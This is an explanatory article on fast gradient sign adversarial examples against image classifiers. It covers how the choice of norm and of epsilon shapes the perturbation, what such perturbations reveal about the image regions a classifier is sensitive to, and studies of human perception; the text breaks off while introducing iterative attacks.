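# Fast gradient sign adversarial examples as a test of which image regions a classifier relies on, and how the choice of norm affects the answer

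## What is a fast gradient sign adversarial example?

A fast gradient sign adversarial example is an image that someone has altered very slightly, by the same small amount at every pixel, so that an image classifier gives it the wrong label. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) proposed the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) for making these alterations, as a faster replacement for the searches that earlier researchers had used. The method computes the gradient once, which shows how the classifier's error would respond to a change in each pixel, and then moves every pixel a fixed distance in the direction that increases the error. Most people who use FGSM want to measure how easily a classifier goes wrong, or to train one that goes wrong less easily. Because the gradient depends on the classifier, it also gives some indication of which parts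 of an image the output responds to, and researchers have used FGSM and related methods to study this too.

### Images, classifiers and input gradients

A digital image is an array of numbers. A greyscale image has one number per pixel, for brightness, and a colour image has three, for red, green and blue. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels holds 3 × 224 × 224 = 150,528 numbers. *How Many Dimensions Are Required To Find an Adversarial Example* (2023) uses images of this size in its experiments on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Image files usually store each number on a scale from 0 to 255, and software commonly divides by 255 so that the values run from 0 to 1.

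A classifier turns this array into one score, or logit, per class. Logits can be any real numbers, and the softmax function converts them into probabilities that add up to 1. In a convolutional classifier, the early layers slide small filters (grids of learned weights) across the image and compute a weighted sum of the values under the filter at each position. The network then applies a simple nonlinear function to each sum, usually the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which sets negative sums to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Pooling layers shrink the result, e.g. by keeping only the largest value in each small window, and the last layers combine the remaining values into logits. In *Adversarial Example Generation*, a tutorial for the software library PyTorch, Inkawhich (2018) attacks a small network of this kind with two convolutional layers of 32 and 64 filters, one pooling step,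 and two more layers that reduce 9,216 values to 128 and then to 10 logits, one for each handwritten digit.

Training adjusts the weights, θ, to lower a loss, J(θ, x, y), which is a single number that compares the classifier's output on image x with the correct label y. A common loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the correct class, which is about 0.1 when that probability is 0.9 and about 4.6 when it is 0.01. To find which way to adjust each weight, the training software computes the slope of the loss with respect to that weight, working backwards from the loss through the layers (backpropagation). Continuing this calculation past the first layer to the image gives the input gradient, ∇ₓJ, a list of slopes, one for each pixel value, that measure how fast the loss changes as that value changes. Computing the input gradient directly requires access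 to the network's weights, which is why Inkawhich classes FGSM as a white-box attack.

### The slow method that came first

Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, defines an adversarial example as an input that an attacker has designed to make a model err. An input that fails to fool the model still counts, so it makes sense to speak of a classifier's error rate on adversarial examples. An untargeted attacker wants any wrong label, whereas a targeted attacker wants a particular one. Goodfellow gives the example of a face recognition system at the door of a secure building, where an intruder has to be mistaken for someone with access.

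In late 2013, Christian Szegedy and colleagues showed that changes too small to see could reliably make a deep network misclassify a photograph, and they introduced the term "adversarial example". Battista Biggio and colleagues had published similar gradient-based attacks earlier that year. The first adversarial examples for deep networks were targeted, meaning that Szegedy's group looked for a small perturbation that raised the probability of a chosen class while keeping all pixel values within their valid range. They used L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimiser that improves its answer over many rounds. They also noticed that an image altered to fool one network often fooled others, including networks with a different design or different training data. Training a network on adversarial examples requires producing new ones constantly as the weights change, and Goodfellow and colleagues judged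 L-BFGS too slow for that.

### The formula, step by step

FGSM replaces the search with one line:

x' = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y))

The new symbols are x', the altered image, and ε (epsilon), a small number that the attacker picks. Inkawhich's code follows the formula almost term by term. A forward pass runs the image through the network to produce the logits and, with the correct label, the loss. A backward pass then works from the loss back to the pixels to compute the input gradient, while the weights stay fixed. The sign function replaces each positive slope in the gradient with +1 and each negative slope with −1, and leaves zeros unchanged. The code multiplies these signs by ε to get the perturbation, δ, and adds it to the image. This can push values outside the valid range, so the code finally clips them, setting anything above 1 to 1 and anything below 0 to 0.

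Four pixels with invented slopes show the arithmetic for ε = 0.1.

| Pixel value | Slope of the loss | Sign | After the step | After clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.80 | +1 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0.20 | −0.01 | −1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.97 | 0.30 | +1 | 1.07 | 1.00 |
| 0.40 | 0 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The slope at the first pixel is eighty times as steep as the slope at the second, yet both pixels move by 0.1. Multiplying each slope by the distance its pixel moved gives a predicted rise in the loss of 0.080 + 0.001 + 0.009 = 0.090, and the first pixel accounts for almost nine tenths of it. A picture of an FGSM perturbation is therefore a poor guide to which pixels matter, because it shows only the direction of each slope. The size has to be read from the gradient itself.

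FGSM uses the sign of the gradient because it limits the largest change to any single pixel (the L∞ norm; other norms lead to different steps). For a small perturbation, the loss rises by roughly the sum, over all pixels, of the loss's slope with respect to each pixel times that pixel's change. If no pixel may change by more than ε, each term is largest when the pixel changes by the full ε in the direction given by the sign of its slope, however shallow the slope is.

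As written, the formula is untargeted, since it only drives up the loss for the correct label. For a targeted attack one computes the loss for the wanted class, t, and steps downhill instead:

x' = x − ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, t))

The review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) describes the targeted form as a single step of gradient descent towards the image with the lowest loss for class t among all images within ε of the original. A single step may not reach that image, and later attacks take many smaller steps.

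The accuracy of Inkawhich's digit classifier falls gradually as the ε of the untargeted attack increases. On the 10,000 test images, it is 99.1% without an attack, 87.4% at ε = 0.1, 48.6% at ε = 0.2 and 14.1% at ε = 0.3. The changes to the images start to show at about ε = 0.15 and are obvious at 0.3, although a person can still read the digits.

### Why many small changes add up

It is not obvious that invisible changes should affect the output at all. Goodfellow and colleagues explained the effect with a single linear unit, which multiplies each of its n inputs by a weight and adds up the products. If w is the list of weights, the unit's output on the altered image is w·x + w·δ, so the perturbation contributes w·δ. With every entry of δ limited to ε, the contribution is largest when each entry has the same sign as its weight, i.e. when δ = ε · sign(w). All the products are then positive.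 If the weights have an average absolute size of m, the output shifts by

ε · m · n

The limit on any one pixel stays at ε regardless of how many pixels there are, whereas the shift grows with n.

For a 224 by 224 colour image, n is 150,528. Let m be 0.01 and let ε be 1/255, a single step on the scale from 0 to 255. The shift is then 150,528 × 0.01 ÷ 255, or about 5.9. If the unit's output were the difference between the logits of two classes, a shift of 5.9 would change the odds between those classes by a factor of about 365.

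Random changes of the same size have very little effect. Suppose a coin toss decides whether each pixel goes up or down by 1/255. Most of the products of weight and pixel change then cancel. If every weight has size 0.01, the typical shift is 0.01 × √150,528 ÷ 255, or about 0.015. Choosing the right sign for each pixel makes the shift nearly 400 times larger.

The argument is exact for logistic regression, which applies a single linear unit and converts its output to a probability, so FGSM finds the most damaging perturbation that ε allows. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. It misclassified 1.6% of ordinary images and 99% of FGSM images at ε = 0.25. To extend the argument to deep networks, they hypothesized that perturbations computed from a linear approximation of the loss should damage these networks too, since ReLU networks and several other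 popular designs are kept nearly linear to make them easier to train.

### The results of 2014

The best-known demonstration in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* uses GoogLeNet, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet. The network labels a photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence. After an FGSM step with ε = 0.007, the photograph looks the same to a person, but the network labels it "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. The network labels the pattern of signs alone "nematode" with 8.2% confidence. An ε of 0.007 matches the smallest step in an 8-bit image after GoogLeNet converts pixel values to real numbers.

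The same paper measured error rates on two standard collections of small images, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (colour photographs in ten classes). Softmax regression is the many-class version of logistic regression. A maxout network is a deep network in which each unit outputs the largest of several linear functions.

| Model | Images | ε | Error rate under FGSM | Average confidence in its errors |
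|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax regression | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |
| Shallow RBF network | MNIST | 0.25 | 55.4% | 1.2% |

The rows are not closely comparable, because ε does not mean the same thing in each. On MNIST, 0.25 is a quarter of the brightness range, and the change is easy to see. Goodfellow and colleagues defended this choice by arguing that MNIST pixels are effectively either ink or no ink, so a classifier should tolerate changes of that size, as human readers do. Preprocessing left the CIFAR-10 image values with a standard deviation of about 0.5, so an ε of 0.1 is a fifth of a standard deviation. The models are also small, undefended ones from 2014, and their error rates are little evidence of how a present-day classifier would perform.

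The comparison included an RBF (radial basis function) network because it is not close to linear: its units respond strongly only to inputs near a stored centre. It still misclassified more than half of the altered digits, but with almost no confidence, which Goodfellow and colleagues counted in favour of their explanation. In a control experiment that also supported it, they trained a maxout network on digits with a random +ε or −ε added to each pixel. This network still misclassified 86.2% of FGSM images, compared with 89.4% for the ordinary network. Training on random noise does not prepare a network for changes whose signs all match those of its gradient.

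### The dispute over the linear explanation

FGSM works on ordinary networks, but researchers disagree about why. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, objected that a linear unit's normal output grows with the number of pixels just as the change caused by the perturbation does, so the change gets no larger relative to the output. When they enlarged MNIST digits from 28 by 28 to 200 by 200 pixels, a linear classifier became no easier to fool. They argue that adversarial examples arise where the boundary between two classes is tilted so that it lies close to the data, which can happen when training fits directions in which the images barely vary.

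In *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) kept the linear argument but corrected how fast the shift grows with the number of inputs, n. A unit's starting weights are normally set to a typical size of 1/√n, so the shift grows with √n instead of n. In the worked example, the weights would be about 0.0026 and the shift would be about 1.5 instead of 5.9, which is still nearly 400 times the effect of random changes. They proved the √n growth for a wide class of untrained networks, and in their experiments it persisted after training unless they regularised the networks heavily.

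The most direct evidence against near-linearity comes from *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019). A ReLU network divides the space of possible images into many pieces and is exactly linear inside each one. Sotoudeh and Thakur computed every point where the straight line from an image to its FGSM version crosses from one piece into another. The line crossed many pieces, usually more than a line of equal length in a random direction, whereas a strict reading of the linear explanation predicts that both ends lie in the same piece. The gradients along the line differed from the gradient at the original image by more than 250% on average.

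In *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021) proved that in untrained, random two-layer networks, one step along the gradient, without the sign function, is very likely to reverse the output. The step has a length of about 1, while the input has a length of √n, and the gradient hardly changes over distances well short of √n. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) extends the result to random networks with more layers.

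These proofs concern random weights, so they do not refute what Sotoudeh and Thakur measured in trained networks. FGSM also requires much less than a constant gradient to succeed. One step will raise the loss as long as the slopes along the path agree, on balance, with the signs at the starting point. But Sotoudeh and Thakur's measurement is evidence against treating the input gradient as an accurate description of a trained network all the way out to the attacked image.

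### From an attack to a test of regions

Each entry of the input gradient corresponds to a particular location in the image. If small changes in one region alter the output a lot, and equally small changes elsewhere do not, that region may matter to the classifier's decision. Researchers use FGSM and related methods to compare image regions on this basis.

An artificial problem in Tanay and Griffin's paper is the most favourable case for this reasoning. In each 100 by 100 pixel image, the left half is random noise, and the right half is all black in one class and all white in the other. A linear classifier trained on 5,000 images of each class separated them perfectly, with weights near zero in the left half and near one in the right. The sizes of the slopes therefore identify the half that carries the information. The FGSM perturbation would not, because it changes every pixel with a nonzero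 weight by the full ε, however small the weight.

Sensitivity and reliance coincide in this example, but they can differ. Sensitivity is how much the output changes in response to a slight change in a region. Reliance is how much the prediction on the unperturbed image depends on the information in that region. An input gradient measures only sensitivity, and only for very small changes. Suppose a unit's output rises with a region's brightness until it reaches a ceiling. If the region is far brighter than the ceiling requires, dimming it slightly changes nothing, but blacking it out would remove the output altogether, so reliance is high even though sensitivity is zero. The reverse can also happen. Tanay and Griffin showed that a classifier's boundary can tilt along a direction in which the data do not vary, without changing the label of any image in the data. If every photograph in a collection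 has the same black border, a classifier could therefore be very sensitive to changes in the border, even though the border carries no information about the class.

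## How does the choice of norm change the perturbation?

FGSM limits only the largest change to any one pixel value. Limiting a different norm changes the best perturbation, even though the classifier, image and gradient stay the same. Under an L2 limit, each value changes in proportion to its gradient component, and under an L1 limit, only one value changes. Anyone who reads a perturbation as a map of what a classifier responds to therefore needs to know which norm was limited.

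### Four ways to measure a perturbation

A norm turns a perturbation δ, with its n separate changes, into one number for its size. Most of the norms in use belong to one family:

‖δ‖ₚ = (|δ₁|ᵖ + |δ₂|ᵖ + … + |δₙ|ᵖ)^(1/p)

Setting p to 1 gives the L1 norm, and 2 gives the L2 norm. As p grows, the largest change dominates the sum, and in the limit the result depends only on that change, which gives the L∞ norm. The table shows each measure for the perturbation (0.3, −0.4, 0, 0).

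| Norm | What it measures | Size of (0.3, −0.4, 0, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Number of values that change | 2 |
| L1 | Sum of the absolute changes | 0.7 |
| L2 | Euclidean length | 0.5 |
| L∞ | Largest single change | 0.4 |

L0, the number of changed entries, is called a norm only by custom, because doubling every change would double a true norm but leaves this count the same. Papers also differ over whether they count whole pixels or colour values, of which a colour pixel has three. Xu, Evans and Qi (2017) point out in *Feature Squeezing* that an L∞ limit lets an attacker alter every value in the image, an L2 distance can stay small when many values change slightly, and L0 ignores how much each pixel changes.

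### The best single step under each limit

If g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, a small perturbation δ changes the loss by about g·δ. For a chosen norm, the fast gradient method takes one step, using the δ that maximizes g·δ subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε. FGSM is the L∞ case.

Under an L∞ limit of ε, the perturbation is δ = ε · sign(g), and the loss rises by ε times the sum of the absolute values of the entries of g.

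An L2 limit constrains the combined size of the changes to all the values. The sum g·δ equals ‖g‖₂ · ‖δ‖₂ · cos θ, where θ is the angle between the gradient and the perturbation, so it is largest when the two point the same way. This gives δ = ε · g/‖g‖₂ and a rise of ε‖g‖₂. Because the L2 norm squares each change, adding to a large change uses up more of the limit than adding the same amount to a small one, so the best perturbation also changes values with smaller gradients.

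Under an L1 limit, a given amount of change counts the same toward the limit whichever input value the attacker changes. The loss therefore rises most when the attacker moves only the value with the largest absolute slope, by ε in the direction of the sign of its slope, and leaves the others unchanged. The loss rises by ε times that absolute slope. If two values tie for the largest absolute slope, any split of ε between them raises the loss by the same amount.

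An L0 limit restricts how many values change but not how far each one moves, so the valid range of pixel values has to bound the size of the changes. To change k values in a single step, the attacker multiplies the magnitude of each value's slope by the distance the value can move in the direction that increases the loss, then moves the k values with the largest products to the end of their range. The attacker may therefore choose a dark pixel with a moderate upward slope over a nearly white pixel with a steep one.

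Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved that a small Lp attack of size ε raises the loss by ε‖g‖_q, where g is the gradient and 1/p + 1/q = 1. The Lq norm is called the dual of the Lp norm. L1 and L∞ are duals of each other, and L2 is its own dual. The rule holds to first order, meaning as long as the gradient barely changes along the step. The choice of norm therefore also determines how slopes add up in the score for a whole region.

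Balda, Behboodi and Mathar (2018), in *On Generation of Adversarial Examples using Convex Programming*, derived the perturbation itself for any p. In the notation used here, each value changes by

δᵢ = ε · sign(gᵢ) · |gᵢ|^(q−1) / ‖g‖_q^(q−1)

The exponent q − 1 controls how strongly the perturbation favours pixels with steeper slopes. It is 0 for L∞, so all pixels with nonzero slopes change by the same amount, and 1 for L2, so each pixel changes in proportion to its slope. At p = 1.5 it is 2, so a pixel with twice the slope changes four times as much. As p falls towards 1, the exponent grows without limit and the perturbation concentrates on the pixel with the steepest slope.

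### A gradient with four values

If an image has four values and the gradient is g = (6, −3, 2, 0), the L1, L2 and L∞ norms of g are 11, 7 and 6.

| Limit | Perturbation | Rise in the loss | Share of the rise from the first value |
|---|---|---|---|
| L∞, ε = 0.1 | (0.1, −0.1, 0.1, 0) | 0.1 × 11 = 1.1 | 55% |
| L2, ε = 0.14 | (0.12, −0.06, 0.04, 0) | 0.14 × 7 = 0.98 | 73% |
| L1, ε = 0.3 | (0.3, 0, 0, 0) | 0.3 × 6 = 1.8 | 100% |

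The L1 step produces the largest rise, but it moves the first value by 0.3, three times as far as the L∞ limit allows, so this result does not show that L1 is the stronger attack in general.

Suppose we draw each perturbation as a picture in which brightness shows the size of the change. In the L∞ picture, the first three values are equally bright whatever their slopes, as in any FGSM perturbation. In the L2 picture, their brightness keeps the ratio 6 : 3 : 2. The L1 picture is a single dot, which on a 224 by 224 photograph would mark one colour value out of 150,528.

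The L1 dot is also unstable. If the first slope fell from 6 to 2.9, the dot would jump to the second value, whereas the L2 picture would show that the two slopes were now almost equal.

These pictures contain only information that was already in g, and the L∞ and L1 pictures contain much less of it. Clipping to the valid range changes them further. An FGSM picture can have dim patches just because the photograph was already close to white or black there. A large L1 step changes only one value, which soon reaches the limit of the valid range, and software libraries handle this in different ways.

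### Sparse attacks

Attackers who want to change only a few values usually take many steps. The Jacobian saliency map approach, which Papernot and colleagues proposed in 2015, is a targeted attack under an L0 limit, which caps the number of pixels changed. Norton and Qi (2017) describe in *ADVERSARIAL-PLAYGROUND* how it works on handwritten digits. The attack computes the slope of every class's output with respect to every pixel. It scores every pair of pixels by how strongly changing it would favour the target class over the others. It then changes the best pair, recomputes the slopes, and repeats until the classifier gives the target label or the attack reaches the limit.

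A 28 by 28 digit has 306,936 pairs of pixels, and a 224 by 224 colour image has about 11 billion pairs of values, so searching every pair becomes impractical as images get larger. Norton and Qi shortened the search by taking one member of each pair from a short list of the pixels with the steepest slopes for the target class. Their version ran almost twice as fast with a similar success rate.

Carlini and Wagner's L0 attack starts with all values free to change and gradually reduces their number. As Xu and colleagues describe it, the attack runs an L2 attack repeatedly, freezes the least important values after each run, and stops when too few free values remain for the attack to succeed. The values still free just before that point are enough to change the label. The one-pixel attack of Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2019) alters a single pixel, which it finds by an evolutionary search without gradients.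 Elastic-net attacks penalise a mixture of the L1 norm and the squared L2 norm, so they favour few changes and discourage very large ones. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018) names them as the leading L1 attacks of the time.

The few bright spots in an L1 perturbation may not be the places the classifier depends on most. In *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026) capped the change that three multi-step L1 attacks could make to any single value, without changing the total L1 budget. Across 18 combinations of attack, ordinarily trained classifier and image collection, caps of 32/255 or lower preserved a median of 97% of the original success rate. The largest change fell by a median of 80%, and the perturbation spread over nearly three times as many values.

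In one attack on the ImageNet classifier ResNet-50, a cap of 4/255 lowered the success rate only from 89% to 85%, and the changes spread over about eight times as many values. The cap had to apply during the search. When Shirian and colleagues clipped finished perturbations instead, the success rate fell by up to 88 percentage points. Results were less uniform for adversarially trained classifiers. On ordinary classifiers, at least, changing the spots that an uncapped L1 attack picks out is one of many ways to produce a wrong label.

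The perturbation depends on the algorithm as well as the norm. In *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary ℓp Norms in Adversarial Attacks*, Duhme, Eilers and Jiang (2026) varied p from 1 to 2 on nine classifiers and four image datasets. To make the attacks comparable, they set ε separately for each case so that accuracy fell to a third of its normal level. As p rose, perturbations became smoother and, on the whole, less concentrated. Concentration was greatest near p = 1.3, whereas the textbook account puts the peak at p = 1.

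Duhme and colleagues attribute this mainly to a switch of algorithm. Their attack for p = 1 does not work at higher values of p, so they used a different one there. Against most classifiers, the attack for p = 1 altered more values than the other attack did at p = 1.01. On ordinarily trained classifiers, it also placed more of its perturbation on the main object. This last observation comes from looking at example images, not from a measurement, but it suggests that two attacks with nearly the same norm can point to different regions.

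### Why ε does not carry over between norms

An ε of 0.1 means one thing in L∞ and something quite different in L2. For any perturbation of n values,

‖δ‖∞ ≤ ‖δ‖₂ ≤ √n · ‖δ‖∞

The L2 and L∞ norms are equal when only one value changes. They differ most, by a factor of √n, when all n values change by the same magnitude, as under FGSM. For a 224 by 224 colour image, √n is about 388. If every value moves by 8/255, the perturbation has an L∞ size of 0.031, an L2 size of 12.2 and an L1 size of about 4,722.

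An L2 limit of 12.2 also permits very different perturbations. Turning a black 7-by-7-pixel patch white changes 147 values by 1 each, for an L2 size of 12.1. L1 budgets are usually far below the L1 size of an FGSM step. Shirian and colleagues used an L1 budget of 20 for ImageNet, less than a two-hundredth of the FGSM step's 4,722. Their uncapped attack on ResNet-50 still had an 89% success rate.

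Simon-Gabriel and colleagues suggest converting with εₚ = ε∞ · n^(1/p), which keeps the typical change per pixel the same. The first-order rise in loss is then the same in every norm if all slopes have about the same size, but it differs if the slopes are uneven. In the four-value example, ε∞ = 0.1 converts to 0.2 in L2 and 0.4 in L1, and the rises are 1.1 in L∞, 1.4 in L2 and 2.4 in L1. The conversion favours norms that let the attacker concentrate on steep slopes, so comparing success rates at "equivalent" values of ε partly measures how uneven the gradient is.

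### The case against L2, and a reply

Goodfellow argues that researchers should choose a norm by how well it preserves labels. Nobody can label every altered image by hand, so experimenters assume that an image close enough to a labelled one has the same label. The best norm for this purpose covers as many altered images as possible without including any whose true class has changed. On this view, the perturbations do not have to be invisible.

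Goodfellow's evidence comes from MNIST digits. In L2, the closest pair of different digits, a 4 and a 9, are 2.83 apart. Adding random noise of up to 0.3 to every pixel of a 4 leaves it an obvious 4 but moves it 4.8 away, further than a 9 can be from a 4. L∞ orders these distances correctly, because the noisy 4 is 0.3 from the original and no two different digits in the comparison are closer than 0.76. (The comparison leaves out 1s, many of which look like 7s.) An L∞ limit stops an attacker from concentrating the whole perturbation on the few pixels that would draw or erase a stroke. L0 and L1 also fail this test, but Goodfellow allows that they can do better on other examples and mainly wants to discourage L2.

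Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, had already objected to an earlier version of this argument. Goodfellow had noted that an L2 limit of 3.96 includes both a natural 3 and a natural 7, whereas an L∞ limit of 3.96/√784, or 0.14, rules out such changes. Fawzi and colleagues replied that the comparison is unfair to L2, because every perturbation within the L∞ limit also satisfies the L2 limit, and the L∞ region is a tiny part of the L2 region. With 784 pixels, it fills less than one part in 10²⁴⁰ of the volume. One would expect the much larger region to contain more images of the wrong class.

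They proposed comparing regions of equal volume. For large n, this means either multiplying the L2 limit by √(2/(eπ)), about 0.48, or roughly doubling the L∞ limit, from 0.14 to about 0.3 in the example of the 3 and the 7. They conceded that L∞ would probably still do better on MNIST, because nearly all MNIST pixels are black or white.

Their counterexample is a set of pale drawings of a basketball, a football and an umbrella. No pixel differs by more than 0.11 between any two drawings, so an L∞ limit of 0.11 lets an attacker turn one object into another. The L2 region of equal volume around the basketball excludes both other drawings. Fawzi and colleagues concluded that the right norm depends on the application.

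Equal volume is a fairer basis for comparison than Goodfellow's original one, but nearly all of the volume in either region consists of noise patterns that no attacker would choose. Matching volumes therefore does not match the perturbations that matter. The dispute is also about how far an attacker may go before the true label changes, so it does not settle which norm better represents the slopes. L2 preserves their proportions, although Goodfellow advises against it for measuring robustness.

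### How well norms match human perception

Many papers nevertheless use a norm as a stand-in for what people can see. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (Sen, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) surveyed 32 papers on attacks and found that 27 used pixel norms. Most of those 27 either followed earlier papers or gave no reason.

A small norm is neither necessary nor sufficient for two images to look alike. Slightly rotating or shifting a photograph hardly alters its appearance but changes almost every pixel value. Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, give examples at 32 by 32 pixels with L∞ distances of at least 0.87, out of a possible 1. To test whether images a small distance apart can look different, they recruited 399 people and asked separate groups to label original images, ordinary adversarial images,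 and images altered to mislead both people and networks. All the alterations stayed within distances that earlier papers had used. When the researchers changed about 4% of the pixels in handwritten digits to mislead people, participants gave the correct digit only 3% of the time. These distance limits therefore permit changes that mislead people, although the result does not show that ordinary attacks produce such changes.

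Sen and colleagues measured how large a perturbation must be before people notice it. Participants increased a perturbation to a photograph of a panda, a macaw or a cat until they could just see a difference from the original. Of the 68 participants, 42 passed the attention checks. If a norm matched perception, all just-noticeable perturbations of one photograph would have about the same size in that norm. Neither L1 nor L∞ met this test. On the panda, people noticed an FGSM perturbation at a median L1 size of 1,068,581, or about four brightness steps per pixel value on the 0 to 255 scale, but they noticed changes to 96 scattered pixels at an L1 size of only 8,928. On the cat, people noticed a change to a patch of 8 by 12 pixels at an L∞ size of 35 steps, and to a patch of 101 by 101 pixels at 12 steps.

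No norm in the family accounts for where in an image the changes fall, although location affects how easily people notice them. Sen and colleagues changed 288 red values in the cat photograph, either at random positions or around the eyes. They changed every value by the same amount, so the two perturbations had the same size in every norm. People noticed the scattered changes at a median of 62 steps and the changes around the eyes at 37. Of the measures compared, the norm with p = 3 came closest to human judgement, but it still varied a great deal. The experiment used only three photographs, and participants could go back to the original, which makes changes easier to spot.

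Two studies show that the value of ε alone does not determine how visible a perturbation is. In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025), 330 people judged whether photographs of birds had been altered. They did poorly at the smallest values of ε, but spotted most of the altered images at 4/255 and over 80% at 8/255. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) reports much lower rates for its attack on models that process both images and text. People who knew to look for alterations spotted 27.4% of the altered images at 8/255 and 42% at 16/255.

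The same paper compared four attacks, all with an L∞ limit of ε = 16. Ten participants each saw 40 images and chose the 20 that looked most altered. They chose 84% of the images from one attack, 54% from another and about 30% from each of the remaining two. All 40 images were adversarial, so these figures clearly rank the attacks by how altered their images looked, but they do not measure how often people would notice each attack alone.

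An L∞ limit of 8/255 does not always preserve the label either. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) examined attacks on a classifier that combines predictions from several resolutions and layers. Successful attacks within that limit "not infrequently" changed what people saw in the image as well. The paper gives no count, and the observation concerns one unusual classifier. Still, when a perturbation makes an image look like another class to people too, the classifier's new answer may be reasonable for the altered image.

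## What does epsilon control, and when does a single step mislead?

The norm determines the shape of a perturbation, and ε determines its size. FGSM computes the gradient once, at the original image, and relies on it for the whole step of size ε. Over a short distance, that gradient predicts the change in loss well, but further out the loss may level off or fall. Some training methods also produce classifiers whose gradients are almost useless to a one-step attack. A classifier can therefore label the FGSM image correctly and still misclassify other images within ε.

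### What a value of ε means

A common L∞ limit for small colour photographs is ε = 8/255. With pixel values between 0 and 1, this lets each value change by up to 8 of the 255 brightness steps in an image file, about 3% of the full range. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, use the 0 to 255 scale and write the same limit as ε = 8.

A small ε measures only the local slope of the loss. As ε shrinks, the rise in the loss divided by ε approaches the sum of the absolute slopes at the image. Saving the result as an 8-bit image rounds away changes much smaller than 1/255, but the measurement can still use them because the network accepts any real number.

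With a large ε, a single step tests whether the classifier errs at one particular point some distance from the original image. The result depends on how the loss changes along the whole path to that point, so a steep slope at the start does not guarantee an error.

### An accuracy curve

Researchers often repeat an attack at several values of ε and plot the accuracy. The current version of Inkawhich's tutorial prints slightly different accuracies from an older run (55.8% instead of 48.6% at ε = 0.2, for example):

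| ε | Brightness steps out of 255 | Accuracy | Fall since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 98.7% | – |
| 0.05 | 12.75 | 96.3% | 2.4 points |
| 0.10 | 25.5 | 90.6% | 5.7 points |
| 0.15 | 38.25 | 77.9% | 12.7 points |
| 0.20 | 51 | 55.8% | 22.1 points |
| 0.25 | 63.75 | 32.5% | 23.3 points |
| 0.30 | 76.5 | 16.5% | 16.0 points |

The signs of the gradient are the same at every ε, so increasing ε moves each digit further along the same line, apart from clipping. Accuracy falls slowly at first and fastest between 0.15 and 0.25. It can fall slowly even where the loss is steep, because accuracy changes only when an image crosses the boundary into another class, and the loss can rise a long way before then.

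On photographs the curve can instead be nearly flat. Kurakin and colleagues attacked Inception v3, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet. Against ordinarily trained networks of this kind, they report an FGSM error rate of about 63% to 69% for every ε from 2 to 32 on the 0 to 255 scale. With a targeted single step towards the class to which the network assigned the lowest probability, accuracy was 30.8% at ε = 2, 27.2% at 4 and 8, and 29.5% at 16.

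### Why the loss can fall as ε grows

Every perturbation allowed at ε = 8 is also allowed at ε = 16, so accuracy against the best possible attack can only fall or stay level. The small recovery in measured accuracy at ε = 16 therefore means that the attack has become less effective, not that the network copes better with larger perturbations.

Let s be the list of gradient signs at the original image. The total change in the loss after an FGSM step is the sum of the slopes along the path:

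J(x + εs) − J(x) = ∫₀^ε s · ∇J(x + ts) dt

At the start, s · ∇J is the sum of the absolute slopes, because every sign in s matches the sign of its slope. Further along, some slopes change sign, so their terms in the sum become negative. Once these terms outweigh the positive ones, moving further lowers the loss.

The simplest case is a loss with constant downward curvature, c, along the path. The loss then changes by ε‖g‖₁ − ½cε², where g is the gradient at the original image. With ‖g‖₁ = 11 and c = 220, the loss rises by 0.275 at ε = 0.05 and returns to its original value at ε = 0.1. A ReLU network bends abruptly at the borders between its linear pieces instead of curving smoothly, but the effect on a long step is the same.

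*SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest measured example, a network that had been through a failed run of FGSM training at a fixed ε of 8/255. Its accuracy dropped sharply for a step of 2/255 but was unexpectedly high for a step of 6/255. For steps in the opposite direction, accuracy was high at 2/255 and low at 6/255. Anyone who tested this network only at 6/255 would have missed errors much closer to the image.

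### Taking many small steps

An attacker can follow a changing gradient by recomputing it. Kurakin and colleagues' basic iterative method, or iterative FGSM, starts at x₀ = x and repeats

xₖ₊₁ = clip(xₖ + α · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, xₖ, y)))

Here α is the step size, and clipping moves any value that is more than ε from its original back to exactly ε away. They used a step of one brightness level, with 10 steps for ε = 8 and 20 steps for ε = 16.

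Projected gradient descent (PGD), which Aleksander Madry and colleagues made the standard attack with *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), uses the same update. Written for the perturbation, it is

δ ← clip(δ + α · sign(∇J(θ, x + δ, y)), −ε, ε)

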